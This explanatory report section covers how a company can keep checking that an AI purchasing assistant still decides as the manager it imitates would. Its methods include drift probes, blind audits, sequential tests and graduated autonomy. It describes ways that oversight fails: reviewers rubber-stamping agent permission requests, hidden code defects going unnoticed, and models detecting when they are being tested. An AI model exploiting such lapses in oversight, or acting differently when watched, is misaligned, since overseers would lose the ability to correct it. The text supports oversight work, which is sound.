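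Embedding distance can miss the change that matters most, because "I would approve this desk" and "I would not approve this desk" use nearly the same words. For purchasing, it would be better to count changed decisions. Suppose the company gives the assistant the same 100 old requests twice at handover, and 3 decisions differ between the two rounds. If 11 differ from the first round six months later, the assistant has probably changed, since ordinary inconsistency explains only about 3. Several such rounds at handover could be used to set the alarm threshold. Current models often detect that they are being tested, so real cases are better probes than invented ones.

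Like most remedies for persona drift, probes use the assistant's early behavior as the standard, so they can't detect errors it has made from the start or changes in the manager. Internal signals, such as a model's position on the Assistant Axis, don't reveal these either.

### Comparing behavior with a baseline

The company can also compare the assistant's ordinary decisions with a baseline from before handover, without asking it anything. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues for keeping a behavioral profile of each version of an AI system and monitoring it for drift. The paper presents a framework rather than test results, so the example here only illustrates the arithmetic.

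Suppose the manager approved 70% of the 3,600 requests in her log. The assistant now handles 300 requests a quarter. If nothing has changed, the difference between its approval rate and hers has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 300 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 3,600) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

An alarm set at three standard errors would go off if the assistant approved more than about 78% or fewer than about 62% of requests, so the assistant could approve 24 extra requests every quarter without setting it off. A threshold of two standard errors would reduce that to 16. But a company that applied the lower threshold to 20 separate statistics, such as the average order or each supplier's share, should expect about one false alarm a quarter.

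Averages also hide errors that cancel out. If the assistant approves 30 requests the manager would refuse and refuses 30 she would approve, its approval rate doesn't change, though it has decided a fifth of the quarter's requests differently from her. The rate can also rise when the assistant is still deciding as she would, because staff have started asking for cheaper things. Comparing rates separately for monitors, laptops and furniture would reduce both problems, but each group would contain fewer requests, so only larger changes would stand out.

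These statistics are most useful for catching sudden changes, such as a software update that makes the assistant more lenient. Finding out whether the demonstrator would agree with particular decisions still requires asking her about a sample of them.

### If the person has died or withdrawn

If the manager dies, or leaves and refuses further involvement, the company can still test the assistant against her old records. It could set aside 100 of her decisions that the assistant has never received in training, in a prompt or in a searchable archive, and test it on them after every update. A fall from 90 matches to 75 would be good evidence that an update had made the assistant a worse copy of the manager as recorded.

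A steady score of 90 is limited evidence, because old requests don't test the conditions the assistant has since created. The test also loses value if developers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes, because the 100 decisions then effectively become training data. The company could also track how many current requests closely resemble anything in her records. If that share falls from 80% to 40%, the records are relevant to half as large a share of the assistant's decisions.

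A manager who has withdrawn still has opinions about purchases, and perhaps about whether the company should copy her at all, but the company no longer learns them. After her death, she has no current opinion for the assistant to match. In both cases, the company can use the records to check whether the assistant decides old cases as she did, but not whether she endorses what it does now.

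## Checking the agent against the person by sampled audits

If the purchasing manager is still willing to answer, the company can ask her about a sample of the assistant's current decisions. This audit briefly restores some of the supervision that ended at handover.

### Running a blind audit

Suppose the assistant matched the manager on 90% of requests at handover, and a year later the company wants to know whether it still does.

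1. The company draws requests at random from everything the assistant received that quarter, including any it left unanswered. Because the draw happens afterwards, the assistant can't behave differently on the requests that the manager will check.
2. The manager receives each request with the file as it stood that day, including the remaining budget, but without the assistant's decision. She decides, and the system locks her answer.
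3. The company counts the disagreements and records how much money each one involved.
4. The system then shows her the assistant's decision and asks whether she would accept it. The company keeps this answer separate.
5. Some weeks later, a few of the same requests come back to her among new ones, to measure how often she repeats her own decisions.

As with the survey retests, her consistency limits how often the assistant can be expected to agree with her. If she gives the same answer again on 23 of 25 requests, her estimated consistency is 92%, but the true figure could be from about 75% to 98%. The company should therefore combine the repeats from several quarters.

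Most orders are small, so a random sample contains few large ones. The company can audit large orders more often if it later corrects for having oversampled them. In this invented quarter, she checks every large order and about a fifth of the small ones.

| Size of order | Requests | Audited | Disagreements found | Estimated disagreements in the quarter | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
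| Large | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 | $5,000 |
| Small | 270 | 56 | 4 | 19 | $100 |

Each audited small order represents almost five small orders (270/56), so the estimated disagreement rate is about 25 in 300, or 8%, compared with an uncorrected rate of 10 in 86, or 12%. Weighted by money, the assistant disagrees with the manager on about 18% of the quarter's requested spending. Every kind of request needs some chance of selection, because reweighting can't reveal errors in requests that could not have been sampled.

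The company can also change each request's chance of being audited as results come in, for instance by checking more furniture after a run of bad chairs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) starts with a fixed audit rate, then adjusts each case's chance of a human check using the results so far. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) describes error margins that remain valid when earlier results influence which cases people audit. If the company retrains the assistant on the manager's answers to audited requests, it can't test the assistant on those requests again.

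### Why approving a decision is different from making it

People often accept choices they wouldn't have made themselves, so showing the manager each decision and asking whether it looks right would be an easier but weaker check.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers label the themes in quotes from community conversations. When the workers labeled quotes about health and vaccines without help, only 40% of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by a majority of them. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's average F1 score, measured against the workers' labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save the workers time.

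Crowd workers have little stake in such labels, but experts are also susceptible. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A common measure of influence in such studies is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

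If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

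The order in which people receive information also affects their judgment. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries swayed people's ratings more when they appeared before user reviews than after them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance.

Blind review, in which people decide without seeing the model's answer, can take longer and sometimes changes the results only a little. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 text fragments, then tried labeling without seeing the model's labels. Their agreement fell only slightly, while the work took about 50% longer. The test was tiny and the annotators judged emotions by intuition, so it's weak evidence that a company can skip the blind step.

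The company can measure both the match rate and the acceptance rate if the manager locks in her own answer before seeing the assistant's, then says whether she accepts its choice. Suppose her answers match the assistant's on 69 of 86 requests, and she then accepts its choice on 9 of the other 17. The match rate is 80%, but if she also stands by the 69 matching decisions, the acceptance rate is 91%. A company that only asked for her approval would conclude that nothing had changed since handover.

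### How many decisions she has to make

The size of an audit depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives this formula for detecting a change in the rate of defects, which here are disagreements:

n ≥ [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

- p₀ is the disagreement rate at handover, 0.10.
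- p₁ is the rate the company wants to be able to detect, 0.20.
- z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% when a change in either direction counts.
- z₂ is 0.84, which gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it has happened.

The result is

n ≥ [(1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 86

At two minutes per decision, the audit takes the manager just under three hours. The company would expect 8 or 9 disagreements if nothing had changed, and it would raise the alarm at 15.

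| What the company wants to detect | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| Agreement has fallen from 90% to 80%, counting changes in either direction | 86 |
| The same, with a correction because disagreements come in whole numbers | 96 |
| The same as the first row, but counting only a fall | 69 |
| Agreement has fallen from 90% to 85%, counting changes in either direction | 316 |
| Agreement has fallen from 90% to 80%, when the 90% is itself an estimate from an equally large sample | 199 before and 199 after |

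Detecting a change half as large takes nearly four times as much work. The last row, calculated with the standard formula for comparing two samples, is a reason to test the assistant thoroughly before handover, while the manager's decisions are still plentiful.

Rare but serious disagreements, such as signing a contract she would never have signed, are much harder to rule out. If n audits find none, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, as

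1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 audits find no serious disagreements, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is 2.95%, or about nine serious disagreements a quarter. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for estimating this limit, the "rule of three", which is to divide 3 by the number of cases. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the manager would need about 3,000 audits without a serious disagreement, which would mean auditing every request for two and a half years.

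It is more practical to work out where serious mistakes can happen. If only 30 requests a quarter are large enough to do real damage, she can check all of them in an hour, which leaves no sampling error for that quarter.

### Checking the results as they come in

The company will probably want to check the results every week. With an ordinary test, each check is another chance for an unlucky run to cause a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the overall chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get one eventually.

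Adding more cases after an inconclusive result causes the same problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn against this when comparing robot policies. Their sequential test, which allows a decision after every trial, needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods.

The simplest sequential test that Zhou and colleagues describe suits the purchasing audit well. The company keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each audit, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result if agreement were 80%, divided by its probability if agreement were still 90%:

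- If the manager and the assistant agree, the score is multiplied by 0.8 / 0.9, or 8/9.
- If they disagree, the score is multiplied by 0.2 / 0.1, or 2.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If agreement is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how often the total is checked. The table shows one invented run.

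| Audits so far | Disagreements so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 9 | 13.3 |
| 41 | 10 | 26.6, so the alarm goes off |

If agreement has really fallen to 80%, the alarm takes a little over 70 audits on average, though some runs take far longer.

The score shrinks while the agent performs well, which makes a later decline slower to detect. After 100 audits with 90% agreement, the score is about 0.025 and would have to grow roughly 800-fold to raise an alarm. Zhou and colleagues address this by starting a new score at every audit and adding the scores together, with weights that sum to 1. The total keeps the same limit on false alarms and responds better to changes that begin late.

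An auditor can also search for weak spots. In one test, a language-model system extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It matched human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Such a search can show that the assistant handles some kind of request badly, but it can't estimate average agreement, because the auditor chose the hard cases. Passing the search also doesn't prove much if the auditor is bad at finding faults.

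### Finding out what changed

A fall from 90% to 80% doesn't show why the manager and the assistant disagree more. To find out, the company can have the manager also re-decide the 100 old requests used to test the assistant for drift, provided it has both parties' answers from before handover. Since the requests are the same, any new answer must come from the assistant or the manager. Through ordinary inconsistency, the assistant again changes about 3 of its answers, and the manager changes about 8 of hers.

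| What changed | How the company can tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has degraded | It changes 15 of its answers to the frozen requests, while she changes about 8 | Restore an earlier version and review more decisions until agreement recovers |
| The manager has changed her mind | She changes 20 of her answers, while it changes about 3 | Decide whether the assistant should follow her, and if so, train it on her new decisions |
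| The mix of requests has changed | Neither changes more answers than usual, and agreement on each type of request is steady | Collect her decisions on the types that have become common, and send those requests to a person in the meantime |
| The standard has changed | Neither changes more answers than usual, but scoring last year's audits by this year's rules lowers last year's figure too | Rescore the old audits and set a new baseline |

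A change in the mix of requests can account for the whole fall in agreement. Suppose the assistant matches the manager on 95% of routine requests and 70% of unusual ones. If a fifth of requests were unusual last year, overall agreement was 90%. If three fifths are unusual this year, it is 80%, even though the assistant and the manager decide each type as before. Recalculating this year's figure with last year's mix gives 90% again. Lenders have a similar problem with models that predict who will repay, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes that a different mix of cases can affect how well a model appears to distinguish between them.

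A change in the standard is easy to overlook. For example, the company might start counting "ask for a second quote" as a disagreement when the manager would have approved at once. The agreement rate would then fall suddenly.

Some monitoring methods check whether a change does enough harm to matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a method that triggers a warning only if new conditions make a model significantly worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly tests whether a model's average loss has risen too far above its original level. A company can use methods like these to decide when to investigate, but it still needs the frozen requests to find the cause.

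The assistant may also have changed the mix itself, for example by overspending and leaving less money for later requests. Its answers to the frozen requests stay the same, because those requests come with the budgets the manager left. The best response to this covariate shift is to get the manager's decisions on the situations the assistant has created, as DAgger does.

The assistant should answer the frozen requests twice, once with an empty history and once with a copy of its current history. If its answers change only with the current history, the long conversation probably caused the change, and a restart may be enough to fix it.

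Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, distinguish three of these causes and propose similar responses. When the person's methods change, their system observes the person more and adds new examples. When the agent gets worse, it returns to an earlier version and increases review. When the evaluation criteria shift, it revises the definitions and recalculates past scores. Their list doesn't include a changed mix, although their pilot tested one.

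### Reviewers who stop checking

Some companies rely on a person who approves each decision before it takes effect. The evidence that such reviewers catch mistakes is discouraging.

In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. But the company's figures from real use also suggest that people approve requests out of habit.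 Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found higher rejection rates, but participants still approved 40% to 67% of requests that went beyond the agent's task, depending on the permission system.

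Reviewers often don't know they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, so time spent was a better guide to success than confidence. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

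A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious error, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a manager who has just caught a bad order will soon relax again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. If approving a purchase takes one click and refusing it requires a written reason, the company should expect too many approvals.

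To measure the manager's attention, the company can plant decisions that she would clearly reject, make sure that none of them can take effect, and count how many she catches. Suppose she catches 8 of 20 planted decisions in a quarter and overrules 6 of the assistant's real ones. If she catches real errors at the same 40% rate, the assistant made about 15 (6 / 0.4). This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted decisions, and the true number could easily be anywhere from 10 to 27.

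The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. An order for 400 monitors is easier to catch than an order for one monitor too many. Planting too many errors may also keep her unusually alert, which would make her look more careful than she normally is. Blind audits don't need planted errors, because she never sees a decision she could approve without checking. If she answers carelessly in a blind audit, her answers to repeated cases will be less consistent.

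### Earning autonomy one task at a time

An audit is useful only if the company acts on the result. *The Digital Apprentice*, published in June 2026, describes a system in which an agent gains or loses authority separately for each skill. The agent starts by observing only, and then has three possible levels:

- At L0, it drafts decisions, and a person reviews all of them before they go any further.
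- At L1, it prepares decisions for use, and a person approves each one before it affects anything outside the system.
- At L2, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

Promotion from L0 or L1 depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three periods earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorize the promotion. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate rises above another limit or the agent becomes too uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

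Suppose each period has 50 monitor requests, the limit is 5%, and the manager corrects 6, 5, 4 and then 2 decisions. The correction rate has fallen from 12% to 4%, so the assistant qualifies. But two corrections in 50 could still come from a true rate of about 12%, so the periods should be longer. Taken literally, the rule would also never promote an assistant that needed no corrections from the start, because a rate of zero can't fall.

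The larger problem is that the correction rate measures approval after the reviewer has seen the agent's choice. It falls when the agent improves, but also when the reviewer stops reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend planted checks. At L2, where nobody reviews ordinary decisions, corrections may almost disappear whatever the agent does. A company using this design for a purchasing assistant should therefore also use blind audits to decide when to promote or demote it.

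Weber and Taneja's pilot is weak evidence that the system works, and both work for Pheo Inc, which developed it. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 after a switch to a different way of generating answers. They report no confidence intervals, and the pilot didn't test the promotion and demotion rules.

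Other proposals have a similar structure. *HAIF* (2026) requires 3 to 8 work cycles at each level before promotion, but lets any team member demote the agent immediately. This imbalance is sensible because an unnecessary demotion takes up some of the manager's time, while a late one may leave the company with a bad contract.

The thresholds have little evidence behind them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a suggested cutoff of 95% unmodified approvals and notes that no measurement supports it. It adds that an agent shouldn't be promoted if approvals and reversals of its work both rise. *ARC* (2026) proposes that a robot complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. It describes these numbers as untested. By the same kind of calculation as for rare disagreements, a robot with one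 intervention in 400 hours could still have a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit.

Setting a separate level of autonomy for each skill suits purchasing. The assistant could order keyboards on its own, since the manager can correct a mistake next month, while every contract would still go to her.

### When the agent has shaped the reviewer

A blind audit keeps the assistant's decision on the audited request from influencing the manager. But after a year of reading the assistant's other decisions, the manager may have started to decide more like it, which would raise agreement even if the assistant hadn't improved.

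The frozen requests include her answers from before handover, so the company can check whether her changed answers have moved toward the assistant's. If she changed 20 answers and 16 of them now match the assistant's where they didn't before, its influence is a plausible explanation. For prices, the company can adapt the weight of advice. Suppose she would once have paid up to $300 for a monitor, the assistant pays up to $500, and she now says $400. She has moved halfway to the assistant's limit, since (400 − 300) / (500 − 300) = 0.5.

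If her answers move toward the assistant's, the assistant didn't necessarily cause the change. Monitors may cost more now, and both may have been responding to the same market. The company could test this better by choosing a few types of request at random before handover and never showing her the assistant's decisions on them. If her answers move toward the assistant's much more on the types where she has seen its decisions than on the others, its influence is the more likely cause.

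If there is no such comparison, the same requests can go to a colleague who used to decide much as the manager did and has never seen the assistant's work. This is weaker evidence, because colleagues differ for many reasons, but it is still informative if the two used to agree about standing desks and now only the manager approves them.

Her new view may also be better, as it was on average for the pathologists who had an AI's help. But the company should judge how faithfully the assistant copied her by comparing the assistant's answers with those she gave before it could influence her.
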